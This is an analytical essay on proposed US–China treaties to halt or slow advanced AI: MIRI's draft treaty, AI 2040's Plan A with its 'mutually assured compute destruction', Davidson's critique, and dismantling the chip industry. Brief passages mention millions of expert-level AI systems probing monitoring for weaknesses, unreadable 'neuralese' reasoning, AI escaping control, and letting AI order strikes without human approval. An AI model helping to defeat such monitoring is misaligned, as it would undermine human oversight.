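An estimate of AI breakout time would also go out of date much faster. After inspectors left Iran, US intelligence could still work from the 440.9 kg of enriched uranium last recorded there, because uranium does not become more enriched on its own and the enrichment needed for a bomb does not change. If inspectors stopped monitoring an AI treaty, better training methods could soon make the last official breakout time an overestimate, even if neither side had added a chip.

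## The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty to halt advanced AI

In November 2025, four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The treaty would stop the development of more powerful AI but leave nearly all the world's AI chips in service, whereas the Iran deal lengthened breakout time by taking centrifuges out of service. Two of MIRI's leaders had argued in a book that year that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, and the proposed halt could therefore last for decades.

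The United States and China would run the treaty through an Executive Council. They would be its only members at first, and both would have to approve its decisions. A technical body under the Council would track chips, coordinate inspections and propose changes to the limits. In an emergency its director could change a limit immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it.

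### The limits

The draft limits the computing that goes into training a model, and the number of chips that anyone may hold outside monitored sites.

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training a new model with more than 10^24 FLOP | Forbidden |
| Further training, with more than 10^23 FLOP, of a model that existed before the treaty | Forbidden |
| Any training above 10^22 FLOP and within those limits | Needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
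| Training below 10^22 FLOP | Free |
| Holding chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents of computing power, or more than 1,280 GB of memory, in one place or network | Only in registered, monitored sites |

Training GPT-4 took about twenty times as much computing as the ceiling allows, and Scher and colleagues count 50 to 100 models that had exceeded it by mid-2025. They chose a cautious figure because nobody can predict what a model will be able to do before training it. The treaty sets a separate limit for old models because companies have already published the weights of many of them. Inspectors cannot take those weights back, but they could stop anyone from improving the models much.

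Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few individuals own that many. They would take about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP and two years to perform 10^24.

States would have 120 days to register every larger cluster and bring it under monitoring. Large data centres could stay in place under their current owners. Smaller clusters would move to shared sites, where their owners could still use them remotely. An appendix gives a slower timetable. Inspectors would start monitoring sites with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100, but the rest would take up to two years. On that timetable, states would probably miss the 120-day deadline for the smallest clusters.

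Inspectors would use cameras, power measurements and repeat runs of declared work to check what the monitored chips were doing. They could also require slow connections between chips, because training needs much faster links than running a finished model. If they could not verify what a group of chips was doing, its owner would have to switch it off. The technical body would follow new chips from the factory to a registered site.

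Better training methods would gradually make the FLOP limits useless, so the draft also restricts research into better ways to train general-purpose AI, ways to train it outside monitored sites, and the design and manufacture of better AI chips. Research on particular uses, such as diagnosing disease, would remain legal. To check compliance, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track their jobs and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the leading AI companies have only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. But they admit that a small group working on a different kind of AI with ordinary computers might escape notice.

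### Six stages

Scher and colleagues do not expect governments to sign all of this at once, and describe six possible stages.

1. The United States and China pledge not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and start tracking chips.
2. They open secure channels between senior officials, tell each other each year about their most consequential systems and give notice of large training runs.
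3. They negotiate the limits and test ways to verify them.
4. The full treaty takes effect.
5. Researchers work on making superintelligence safe, and governments prepare for its effects.
6. Governments allow its development under continued supervision.

The channel for AI incidents that the two governments set up in September 2026 resembles part of the second stage, but the agreements they listed from that summit did not include the pledge on cyberattacks.

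A gradual approach suits governments that do not trust each other, and arms control has usually developed this way. But nothing would limit training until the fourth stage. Scher and colleagues thought in 2025 that large secret state data centres probably did not exist yet, and warned that governments might build them once they understood what was at stake. Long preliminary talks would give them time to build these centres.

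### What each state would keep

Each state would keep its chips, chip factories, existing models and researchers. The chips would be monitored instead of destroyed, mainly so that they could keep running services such as ChatGPT. But a data centre that runs an old model can usually also train a new one. Scher and colleagues calculate that 100,000 H100-equivalents could use up the entire 10^24 FLOP allowance in under three hours.

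Breakout would take longer than that, since the limit is supposed to be well below the dangerous level, but nobody knows how much longer. The research ban would help by stopping the dangerous level from becoming easier to reach, but a state that expelled its inspectors would already have the chips it needed. The Iran deal capped both the centrifuges in service and the stock of enriched uranium, whereas the draft doesn't cap existing chips or models. The Council could, however, limit how many new chips factories make each year to keep states from stockpiling them for a breakout.

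Scher and colleagues raise this objection. They write that if states dismantled their chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild, which would give others far more time to intervene. They kept the chips because existing AI is useful, and because they are optimistic that strong inspection and a willingness to enforce the rules would be enough. This replaces a physical barrier with a political one, which the Iranian case suggests can disappear quickly.

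The two powers' chips may also be unequal. Suppose one has five times as many as the other, and a decisive system would take it 30 days to train. It expels the inspectors, so the other side notices at once and starts its own run, which takes 150 days. The condition for a timely answer, *d* + *a* ≤ *b* + *w*, becomes

0 + 150 ≤ 30 + *w*,

so the weaker side is safe only if a lead of less than 120 days is not decisive. Equal stocks would remove this problem, but the draft does not require them.

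The weaker side could respond with sabotage instead, and the draft makes that easier. Scher and colleagues want chips kept in a limited number of known sites partly because rivals could then disable them, which should discourage a state from trying to break out. Schell and Mazarr wanted the opposite for virtual arsenals, whose factories had to survive an attack to deter one. The treaty would also give both powers a register of each cluster's location and contents, updated every 90 days. In a crisis, this could serve as a list of targets, as the Soviet Union feared of the American survey in 1946.

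The draft leaves existing models largely free to run because, in August 2025, they did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence. That may soon change, since the September 2026 proposal to copy the Iran deal put self-improving AI only one to two years away. The treaty would then have to restrict how models are used, too, and inspectors would find it much harder to tell whether a model was doing forbidden research or serving ordinary customers than to detect a new training run.

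### Cheating in secret and cheating openly

Most of the draft's inspection rules are meant to catch secret violations. The two powers would each use their own intelligence services, and the technical body would have to share everything it learned with both. Whistleblowers and their families could claim asylum abroad. If a government suspected a hidden site, it could ask for a challenge inspection, and the host would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours. No country would have to accept more than 20 of these inspections a year.

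This procedure is seriously weakened because China and the United States could each block a challenge inspection of their own sites. An inspection needs the Council's unanimous approval, and the two countries would be its only initial members. A formal finding that either had broken the treaty would also need unanimous approval. In 1946 Baruch wanted to remove the veto over punishment, but the draft gives one to the two states most able to cheat. Refusing an inspection would at least be suspicious, and the draft lets any member act on credible evidence without the Council's permission. Enforcement between the two main powers would therefore depend on each government's own intelligence and judgement.

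Scher and colleagues say that their methods for detecting secret violations would not prevent open ones. For open violations they rely on pressure, which would normally start with diplomacy, trade restrictions, frozen assets, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. If these failed, a member could sabotage the violator's AI project by cyberattack, seize its chips or, as a last resort, bomb it. That member would have to publish its reasons and the conditions under which it would stop, and the other members would agree not to treat a proportionate attack as aggression.

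The early steps would probably work best against a small country that needs imported chips, but they would be too slow against the United States or China. A state accused of a violation has five days to explain itself, during which 100,000 H100-equivalents could perform about 4×10^25 FLOP, twice the compute used to train GPT-4. Sanctions usually take months or years to have much effect. The draft allows members to skip the early steps in an emergency, but the two countries would then be left with cyberattacks and military strikes on a nuclear power. Scher and colleagues cite the June 2025 strikes on Iran as a precedent, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

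Governments might therefore respond to an open breakout by racing. In a follow-up post, MIRI warned that if states with their own chips were not certain that a violator could be stopped, they might abandon the agreement and join the race. The threat of such a race is how retained capability is supposed to deter breakout. But if MIRI is right about superintelligence, a second project adds to the danger. A government that believed this would be reluctant to carry out its threat, and a rival that did not believe it might notice that reluctance. Deterrence by racing works best between governments that fear losing the race more than they fear superintelligence, but MIRI's treaty is meant for governments that fear superintelligence more.

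Leaders who suspected a secret project would be in a similar position but with less information. Scher and colleagues concede that leaders may have to weigh the risk that a hidden project will succeed against the risk of ending the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

Suppose a president thinks there is a 10% chance that a rival has a secret project that will succeed, and would regard its success as a total disaster. If the president thinks an open race has a 25% chance of ending in catastrophe, staying in the agreement is safer, even if the president's own country would certainly win the race. If the president puts that risk at 5%, leaving looks safer. Leaders could therefore respond to the same intelligence report by staying or leaving, depending on how dangerous they think superintelligence is. Better inspection helps by lowering the estimated chance of a successful secret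 project, but researchers disagree about how many chips a state could hide. A government might also leave first merely because it feared that its rival's leaders were growing less worried about superintelligence.

### Training spread over many small sites

The original draft used only computing power to decide which clusters had to be registered. It banned training a model across a network of small sites, but each site could be below the registration limit, and inspectors who found one might not be able to prove that it was part of a network. In April 2026, MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* reported on a simulation of such networks and announced a memory limit of 1,280 GB, the memory of 16 H100s.

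The new limit is meant to make a secret network too large to hide. MIRI estimates that it nearly doubles the cost of such a project and requires five times as many sites. The operation would then need tens of thousands of sites, and any of the technicians who had to visit them could report it. The exact figures are uncertain because the estimate extrapolates from published experiments to much larger networks than anyone has built. The change added only one criterion, but MIRI found the need for it within five months of publishing the draft. A treaty in force would need to make such corrections quickly, so the rule letting the director act alone for thirty days is useful.

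### Does the halt ever end?

The draft has no expiry date. Some people who would rather slow AI development than stop it object that this leaves no plan for ending the halt. They expect political conditions to change during a halt lasting decades, which could lead a major power to pull out suddenly, and they think AI safety researchers need more capable models to study.

Supporters of the draft reply that the Council can relax the limits whenever it has reason to, and that people in twenty years will be better able than today's negotiators to judge which reasons are good enough. Scher and colleagues suggest some conditions for doing so, including years of demonstrated success in making AI pursue its makers' goals, strong controls on misuse and a single, internationally monitored project. The Council would also hold a review conference every three years.

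The reply is correct but incomplete. The draft does contain a way to end the halt, but a Council of two could relax the limits only if both members agreed, and either could refuse because the halt suited its own position. If the leading power concluded that the work was safe and its rival still refused, the leader might decide that its only way forward was to leave the treaty.

An end date would not obviously be better. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, surveyed the exit terms of arms control and environmental treaties and found none that set conditions for ending the whole agreement. Most instead cover members that want to leave early. Finke points out that AI developers who expected a fixed-term treaty to lapse would spend the term preparing to resume. Each government would also know the day a breakout became legal, and would want its chips and staff ready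 for it.

Finke's compromise is a five-year agreement that sets up a body to work out the conditions under which development would be safe. If the members could not agree on those conditions by then, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. This would give both powers a reason to work on the conditions early, but it would also bring a crisis every few years if they disagreed.

### Leaving lawfully

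A state that withdraws lawfully announces its intention and stays bound by the rules for a notice period, during which inspectors remain. A breakout gives the other members no such warning. According to Finke, the 1991 START treaty on nuclear arms required six months' notice, New START three months, and the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 two years.

Finke recommends that an AI treaty require four months' notice of withdrawal and allow withdrawal only after extraordinary events. Finke is thinking of a country outside the treaty that suddenly acquires enough chips to catch up. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so a member that gave notice when the outsider began building would be free to act when the outsider finished. Scher and colleagues ask for twelve months' notice, which would bind that member for eight months after the data centre opened,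 and they would rather the coalition stopped the outsider.

Notice reduces the detection time *d* to zero and lengthens the response window by the notice period, but it helps only with responses the treaty still allows. In the example of the unequal powers, suppose the stronger side gives four months' notice. The weaker side can use that time to negotiate, impose sanctions or build data centres, but it cannot start the forbidden training run. If the weaker side gives notice on the same day, both start training four months later, and the stronger side still finishes 120 days ahead. The gap narrows only if the weaker side adds chips during those months.

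Scher and colleagues would put strict conditions on withdrawal. During the twelve-month withdrawal period, a departing state would have to hand over or destroy its large clusters and its advanced chip-making equipment under supervision. After that, it could still face sanctions or attack if it tried to build superintelligence. A state that obeyed these terms would leave with much less ability to rebuild than it had as a member, and its rivals would have years to respond if it tried.

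But this gives a state that wants superintelligence little reason to withdraw lawfully. If it gives notice, it loses its chips, whereas if it stays a member until the day it expels the inspectors, it starts with all of them. Finke argues that states are more likely to violate a treaty that leaves them too little freedom, and that without technical means to stop one another's AI, little besides reputation would make great powers comply. Easier exit terms might persuade a dissatisfied government to give notice instead of cheating, but they would also let it leave with everything it needed.

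North Korea is the main example of a state that left a treaty to build a dangerous weapon. It announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1993, reversed the decision before the notice ran out, then withdrew again in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The sanctions that followed the test did not end the programme. The other members had more than three years to respond before the test, but a long response window is useful only if other governments are willing to act within it.

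Scher and colleagues mention stronger ways to hold a departing state to the treaty's terms, but leave them out of the draft. The two powers could install switches that let each shut down the other's chips, or make chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing their licences. Either measure would work without the departing state's cooperation, provided nobody bypassed the controls. A switch would also let either power cripple the other's AI in a crisis, so they would need to trust each other not to use it first.

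## AI 2040's Plan A and compute held under threat of destruction

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a plan built around the kind of shutdown switch that MIRI left out of its draft treaty. Under the plan, the United States and China slow the improvement of AI software but keep adding chips, so both end up with far more compute than they started with. The plan aims to make this safe by giving each country the means to destroy the other's new data centres.

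### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, March 2025) had already proposed a version of this that needs no treaty, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). If one state tries to dominate AI alone, its rivals sabotage the project before it succeeds, with anything from a cyberattack to a missile strike on a data centre. A state that expects this has little reason to try. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which neither side can attack without being destroyed in return.

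The threat can deter the leader even if the rival is five years behind in AI, because the answer time *a* in the condition for a timely answer, *d* + *a* ≤ *b* + *w*, is however long sabotage takes. But the rival must detect the project in time and be able to reach it.

Critics at MIRI, RAND and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy doubt that this would work. Longterm Wiki summarizes their objections: rivals may not be able to see what a project is doing, nobody has agreed which projects would justify an attack, an attack could escalate, and AI differs from nuclear weapons in ways that undermine the analogy. Escalation seems the most serious objection for the United States and China, because both have nuclear weapons and most of their data centres are on their own territory.

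Plan A can be read as an attempt to create by agreement the conditions that MAIM assumes. Each side opens its research to the other and puts its new data centres where the other can destroy them without bombing the owner's homeland. Hendrycks complained that the plan did not mention MAIM, although he had raised it with the authors beforehand. They apologized and promised a footnote.

### Slower software and more chips

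AI 2040 presents Plan A as a recommendation, in the form of a story. In the story, the deal delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The two governments halt AI development for about six months in 2029 while they set up monitoring, then let it resume at a controlled pace. By the mid-2030s, AI matches the best human experts in nearly every field, and governments hold it there until researchers know how to control anything stronger.

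Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, explained the reasoning in an interview with 80,000 Hours recorded in late July, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. He thinks the main danger is an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and improve themselves faster and faster. Plan A forbids that but lets the economy make full use of AI, so that output nearly doubles every year in the 2030s.

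The deal has to work even if each side expects the other to cheat. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the two powers take joint control of the supply of new chips, locate all existing ones, and send them to data centres that both can audit. Kokotajlo estimates that about 99% of the compute that matters for AI is in large data centres that governments could declare, and that monitoring equipment would add between 0.1% and 1% to the cost of a new one. Plan A also considers a covert project with about 500,000 H100-equivalents, against some 200 million in the world, and predicts that it would progress too slowly to win.

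Data centres that serve customers would stay private, with links between the chips too slow for efficient training. Data centres that train new models or do research would publish everything they do, including each model's design and training methods. Inspectors from several countries would check that the published record was complete.

Publication should slow software progress, because a company gains less from a discovery its competitors can copy the same day. One author has conceded, though, that most of the slowdown would have to come from regulators. Companies could still look for better algorithms, but the member countries would decide which were too dangerous to use.

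### Data centres in Mongolia and Canada

If the deal stopped AI a year short of superintelligence and then collapsed in 2033, Kokotajlo thinks the remaining year of progress might take only a month, because there would be so many more chips. He therefore wants a collapse to leave roughly as much compute as existed when the deal began. The United States and China could each destroy the data centres the other had built since signing, a mechanism AI 2040 calls "mutually assured compute destruction".

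Kokotajlo describes two ways to arrange this and recommends using both. The first is to design new chips to stop working unless they keep receiving a code from the rival. China could then disable American chips by withholding the code, and the United States could do the same to Chinese chips. Governments might suspect a hidden flaw in such a lock, so the second, cruder way is to build new data centres where the rival could destroy them. The United States would build its own in Mongolia, which borders China, and China would build its own in Canada.

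In a crisis, each power could seize the other's sites fairly easily. Knowing this, the owners would probably destroy their own chips first. Kokotajlo compares this with a Chinese missile strike on the data centres of Northern Virginia, just outside Washington, which could easily start a world war.

The consultants of 1946 also relied on geography, but they spread plants among countries so that seizing one would not bring a monopoly. Plan A instead puts each power's most valuable plants within its enemy's reach. Like the 1946 scheme, it has the drawback of giving host countries new leverage, in this case Canada and Mongolia. Kokotajlo sees this leverage as a reason for them to accept, and says that other countries could take their place if they refused. AI 2040 answers the objection that Mongolia lacks the electricity by saying that the builders would put up power stations too.

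Each country would also keep chips in "cold storage", out of its rival's reach, in amounts that match what it had before the deal. According to Forethought's figures from the plan, the United States would hold 80% of these stored chips, China 8% and everyone else 12%. The compute in use would be much more evenly spread by 2040, at 35%, 20% and 45% respectively. A government that triggered the destruction would still have its stored chips, but so would a government caught cheating, which could use them to keep cheating.

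### Dry tinder

In *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson of the research organization Forethought argues that stopping on the brink of an intelligence explosion while piling up chips would make the explosion far faster if the deal broke down. He compares the plan to a city that stops a fire at its gates, then builds huge structures out of dry tinder to help it study the flames.

AI 2040 projects that the world's compute will grow by 0.7 orders of magnitude, or about fivefold, each year from 2030 to 2033. Those three years multiply it by 10^2.1, or roughly 100. One more year at that rate and six at about 0.2 orders of magnitude a year multiply it by 10^1.9, or roughly 100 again. By 2040 the world would therefore have about 10,000 times as much compute as in 2030.

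Davidson cites the authors' estimate that ten times the compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. At that rate, a hundredfold increase makes it 5 × 5 = 25 times faster, and a 10,000-fold increase makes it 5^4 = 625 times faster, which he rounds to 600. In a Lawfare podcast in August, Kokotajlo guessed that ten times the compute would make it only about three times faster. The table applies both estimates to an explosion that would have taken a year in 2030.

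| When the deal fails | Compute compared with 2030 | Duration if 10× compute gives 5× speed | Duration if 10× compute gives 3× speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1× | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2033 | 100× | 15 days | 41 days |
| 2040 | 10,000× | 14 hours | 4.5 days |

The 2040 figures are probably too short. In the LessWrong discussion of *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, a reader pointed out that some steps take time no matter how many chips are available, because a researcher cannot learn from an experiment before it finishes. If only a tenth of the original year consisted of such waiting, the explosion would still take at least about five weeks. Very capable AI might avoid some of this waiting, but it would have to avoid nearly all of it to compress a year into a day.

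Algorithms as well as chips could fuel an intelligence explosion. Under the deal, researchers would keep publishing algorithms that governments had banned as too dangerous, and a cheater could adopt them all immediately. The number of companies and countries able to set off an intelligence explosion would also grow through the 2030s. Davidson concludes that the pause would be unstable, because a government that feared a rival's secret project might start its own to avoid being overpowered. Schelling expected the same race in a disarmed world.

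How much this matters depends on how dangerous AI is without a deal. Someone who thinks an ordinary intelligence explosion is 99% likely to cause human extinction loses little if it happens a hundred times faster. But if a shortage of compute would have prevented any explosion, and the risk of extinction was 10%, the plan could create the danger it was designed to avoid. So the critique should worry people who are fairly optimistic about AI more than those who share AI 2040's pessimism.

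### Detecting and destroying in time

If China needs three days to notice that the United States has cheated and two more to destroy the American data centres, it would act in time in 2033 on both estimates in the table. In 2040 it would be too late on both, unless waiting times slow the intelligence explosion or the United States needs a further lead before it can do anything decisive.

AI 2040 proposes to detect cheating by publishing research. Kokotajlo argues that monthly audits would give a cheat a month to work between visits, and that a few officials might fail to recognize a dangerous experiment presented as safety research. If the records appear live on a public website, rival companies, foreign governments and academics can check them, and the companies have a commercial motive to complain.

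This should work well against a company that breaks the rules carelessly or openly. A government planning a breakout would attack the monitoring first, and by the 2030s it might have millions of expert-level AI systems to search for weaknesses. Davidson suggests that developers everywhere train their AI to refuse such work, but he admits this is tricky because the people who protect the monitoring also need to study its weaknesses.

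A cheating power could also prepare to defend its data centres. It might secretly disable the locks on its chips, disrupt the enemy's forces and fly in troops to hold the sites. Davidson proposes banning each power from keeping any military presence near its own data centres or the country that hosts them. The ban would help with US data centres in Mongolia, but less with Chinese ones in Canada, because China already has no easy way to send troops there.

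Deterrence gets harder if a third power catches up. If Europe could also set off an intelligence explosion, some of its data centres would presumably be within American reach and others within Chinese reach. The United States could not destroy all of Europe's compute by itself and would have to rely on China to destroy the rest. Together, China and Europe could therefore start an explosion that the United States could not stop.

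Even a prompt response might come too late to undo the breakout. Davidson expects a cheat to continually copy its model weights and research findings out of the data centres, so that it would still have them after the chips were destroyed. It could then carry on with the compute it held in cold storage. For the United States, this would be as much compute as it had when the deal began, but running much better software.

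### Would the rival go through with it?

Davidson is most concerned about whether a government would choose to destroy the data centres. Under nuclear deterrence, the United States does not attack Russia because Russia would attack it in return. By the same logic, China would not destroy America's data centres because America would destroy China's. But Plan A depends on China being willing to destroy them if America cheats.

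If the United States cheated, China could destroy the American data centres and lose its own in retaliation, or it could leave them alone and race. The United States would have strong reason to retaliate, because otherwise China would have vastly more chips left. The American threat to retaliate is therefore quite believable, which makes China's threat to enforce the deal less believable. Waltz similarly doubted that the United States would risk its own cities to recover Hamburg.

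The chips each side would have left make enforcement even less attractive to China. In 2040 the United States would have 35% of the working compute and China 20%, a ratio of a little under 2:1. If both sets of data centres were destroyed, only the chips in cold storage would remain, and the United States would have 80% of those to China's 8%, a ratio of 10:1. By AI 2040's fivefold rule, a tenfold advantage in chips would let the United States finish in one year what would take China five.

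The same figures make the American threat more credible. If China cheated, the United States could destroy both sides' data centres and end up with a larger relative lead than before. The deal therefore restrains China better than it restrains the United States, although American cheating would be more dangerous because the United States has the most chips in reserve.

China would consider time as well as the ratio. If it did nothing, it might lose a race lasting days or weeks. If it destroyed the chips, the United States would again need something like a year, perhaps less with its new software. A government that expected to lose either race might well prefer the slower one, because it would have more time to negotiate, threaten or sabotage.

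Enforcing the deal would have an enormous economic cost. A country that cheated but kept its chip factories could quickly replace its data centres, and one that kept its robots could quickly replace the factories. So Plan A also places factories and robots in special zones where the rival can destroy them. Davidson thinks these zones would by then hold most of the physical economy. In the scenario, only 8% of Americans have paid work by 2036 or 2037, and most people rely on a dividend funded by AI, so a president who enforced the deal would cut off most voters' income.

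Davidson cites Nvidia's successful lobbying against American chip export controls as a small example of the pressure such a president would face. Restricting some sales is a far smaller sacrifice than destroying most of the economy, and a few days of hesitation might be enough for the cheating country to succeed.

Kokotajlo agrees the loss would be huge and says it should be. He does not want governments to delete each other's compute over a tariff, so destruction has to be damaging enough that they would use it only to prevent something worse. Lesser disputes would go through ordinary diplomacy. For example, if a Chinese company tried a new training method that alarmed the US government, the two governments would argue and perhaps impose sanctions, and most such projects would stop or turn out to be tolerable.

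Making a government lose its own data centres if it triggers destruction is a reasonable way to prevent frivolous use, but the arrangement becomes less effective as the economy depends more on AI. Suppose a government regards losing its data centres as a tenth as bad as a global catastrophe. If destruction would reliably prevent the catastrophe, the government should trigger it once it thinks the risk is above 10%. If the data centres later support most of the economy and losing them is half as bad as a catastrophe, it should wait until the risk is above 50%. By then there would also be far more chips, which would make an intelligence explosion faster.

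Kokotajlo accepts that the threat might fail. He imagines a new American president who trusts companies that say they have found a safe path to superintelligence. Other governments are only half convinced, but they let the companies proceed because they do not want to wreck their economies over something that will probably be fine. He still thinks this outcome is much better than the present course, since researchers would have had several more years to work on safety, and other governments would have acted if they had been truly frightened.

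That last inference relies on governments judging the danger correctly. Kokotajlo says his greatest worry about Plan A is that regulators will approve a dangerous system. Officials who wrongly thought a system was safe would also see no reason to destroy the data centres running it, so regulatory approval and the threat of destruction could fail together. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* also objects that the plan explains in detail how governments will see what is going on but gives them no procedure for deciding what to do about it. Without an agreed list of violations, a cheat can go as far as it thinks its rival will tolerate.

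Davidson suggests letting very reliable AI systems bomb the data centres as soon as they detect a violation, without human approval. This would make the threat more believable and save days, but a false alarm could destroy most of two economies. It would also go against Trump and Xi's reported understanding that humans should be involved in military decisions.

### Freezing chips instead

Davidson's alternative reverses Plan A. Governments would ban new data centres and chip factories, and let AI improve slowly through better software. If that deal collapsed, the parties would have to build data centres before they could race at full speed, which would give everyone more time to respond.

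Davidson sees two serious drawbacks. First, improving AI through better software is probably less safe than adding chips. More chips let developers run large models that reason in readable text, while better software may produce smaller models that reason in "neuralese", streams of numbers that no one can read. Second, software advances leak, so a covert project would benefit from much of the progress made elsewhere. Davidson would reduce the leaks with better security, and by favouring methods that work only on very large numbers of chips or on specially matched hardware.

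He is unsure which plan is safer overall, but he would start with the freeze because it is easier to abandon. If nobody can make neuralese models trustworthy, governments can allow more chips. But if they started by building chips and then discovered that they could not detect cheating or destroy data centres quickly, they would have to demolish trillions of dollars' worth of equipment that people depend on.

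Kokotajlo calls this a very reasonable alternative that he would be happy to see, but he gives several reasons for preferring his own version. Governments can destroy chips but cannot "uninvent" an algorithm. He suspects that new AI designs are more likely to escape control than larger versions of existing ones. Safe methods may also use compute inefficiently. If one needed ten times the compute, a world that was building chips could make up the difference within a year or two, whereas a world with a fixed number of chips would slow down tenfold.

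His point about uninventing algorithms also counts against Plan A, which would leave banned algorithms published for any cheat to use. But Plan A should produce fewer of them than a deal that relied on software for progress, so his point still somewhat favours Plan A.

A freeze would also affect whether China signed. It would hold China to about a tenth of America's compute, while Plan A would raise it to more than half and make American research public. Davidson counts this against Plan A, because if the deal collapsed and the compute was not destroyed, China would have a much better chance of winning the race and, he fears, ruling the world as a dictatorship. Beijing has the opposite preference, so the terms that would make the deal attractive to China would also make its collapse more dangerous for the United States.

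### How likely is the deal to collapse?

Kokotajlo ranks a breakdown of the deal as the second most worrying way for Plan A to fail, after mistakes by regulators. Something other than AI could trigger the breakdown. For instance, a war over Taiwan could lead both sides to stop publishing their research, and each would then assume the other was racing.

The AI Futures Project gives its odds of a breakdown in a separate supplement. The figures Kokotajlo cites in interviews are for other outcomes. In July, the project put the chance that governments adopt something like Plan A at 5% to 20%, and by August its estimate was 18%. Kokotajlo also gives about a 15% chance of total catastrophe if they do adopt it. That figure covers every cause of catastrophe, including AI that regulators wrongly approve, and excludes cases where a deal collapses without causing one.

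The project has also run about ten war games in which the players start out having agreed in principle to something like Plan A. These went much better on average than the roughly ninety others, which began with the countries still racing. But in about two of the ten, the players limited compute without making research transparent, learned little about safety, and then lost control of AI after a new administration lifted the limits. Ten games among people who mostly know the authors' views cannot establish a probability, but they suggest that an election could end the deal as easily as cheating could.

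Kokotajlo believes a failed Plan A would be no worse than no deal, because the world would understand AI better by then. That is plausible if the new data centres are destroyed. If they survive, the countries that resume the race in 2033 will have a hundred times as many chips as when they stopped, and more countries will be able to compete.

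## Hidden chips after the chip industry is dismantled

Davidson's alternative to Plan A would freeze the number of chips. In the LessWrong discussion of *AI 2040*, a reader asked why the two powers could not go further and dismantle the chip industry. Under this proposal, China, the United States and its allies would destroy a large share of existing AI chips, the factories that make them, the most advanced lithography machines (which print the circuits) and the equipment for building those machines. They would also disperse the engineering teams so that their shared know-how disappeared.

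Dismantling the chip industry is meant to make a collapse of the agreement less dangerous. If governments started racing again, the reader expected them to need 10 to 20 years to rebuild the supply chain and train cutting-edge AI, time they could use to revive the agreement. Scher and colleagues similarly estimated a decade or more, but chose to keep the chips.

The reader also thought governments would be better at policing factories than algorithms. Suppose an Indian company publishes a vague paper about a method that makes its AI subtly smarter. An American regulator with 200 staff takes months to grasp the problem, and by then European and American companies have copied the method. The reader doubted that regulating algorithms could slow progress by more than a factor of two.

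The chip industry is easier to find than an algorithm. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, point out that the industry has bottlenecks besides ASML: three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, and TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors. They think these bottlenecks would let governments halt production, and that nobody could build a secret factory for frontier chips today.

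Dismantling the chip industry would be very expensive. The reader who proposed it first guessed that the stock market would fall at most twice as far as under Plan A. Another reader objected that delaying enormous economic growth by a century is much worse than delaying it by a decade, and the proposer agreed. But Plan A begins with a complete halt, which investors might not believe was temporary, so the proposer still expected Plan A's initial crash to be 30% to 50% as large as the one from dismantling. Both guesses probably understate the wider damage, because the same factories make processors for phones and laptops.

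### What 100,000 hidden chips are worth

Kokotajlo replied that dismantling might be as good as Plan A or better, but would make covert projects more valuable. In the 2040 he imagined, the economy has recovered and negotiations over how to restart AI safely have stalled. A covert project with 100,000 chips has made its algorithms ten or a hundred times more efficient since 2030. It is a few years from automating AI research, and superintelligence would probably follow within a few more. Under Plan A, the same project would give its owner little advantage because everyone else would have so many more chips. He did not think it was obvious which plan was safer.

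The table shows how the balance changes as the rival's declared stock shrinks. AI 2040 puts the world's stock at about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029. This is consistent with AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, which projects 100 million in December 2027, growing 2.25-fold a year. For simplicity, the table treats the whole 200 million as the rival's. Its last column uses the size of the covert project in AI 2040.

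| Rival's declared stock | 100,000 hidden chips, as a share | 500,000 hidden chips, as a share |
|---|---|---|
| 200 million | 0.05% | 0.25% |
| 1 million | 10% | 50% |
| 100,000 | 100% | 500% |

This is the problem behind the Wiesner curve, but the ratio does not show how soon the cheat could build anything dangerous. That depends on how much computation the project needs:

breakout time = required computation ÷ (chips × speed × utilisation).

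Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's theoretical speed that it delivers in practice. At 50% utilisation, 10,000 H100s perform 10,000 × 10^15 × 0.5 = 5×10^18 operations a second. Over a year, which has about 3.15×10^7 seconds, they perform about 1.6×10^26 operations, eight times the computation used to train GPT-4.

Nobody knows how much computation a decisive system would need. In *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, a reader estimated that the fictional OpenBrain used 4×10^28 operations to develop its superhuman Agent-5. The next table uses that number for illustration and shows what happens if better algorithms reduce it.

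| Hidden chips | 4×10^28 operations | Algorithms 10 times better | Algorithms 100 times better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 250 years | 25 years | 2.5 years |
| 100,000 | 25 years | 2.5 years | 3 months |
| 500,000 | 5 years | 6 months | 18 days |

The danger in Kokotajlo's example therefore comes mostly from the algorithms. A project with 100,000 chips and the algorithms of 2030 would be far too slow, but a hundredfold improvement in the algorithms would let it finish in a few months.

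A covert project might find such improvements harder to make after dismantling than under Plan A. Under Plan A it could copy what the open projects published, but after dismantling nobody else would be doing large-scale research. Another reader of AI 2040 estimated that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on having a lot of compute. In *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, one participant thought there had rarely been sudden breakthroughs that work with far less compute than the leading projects use.

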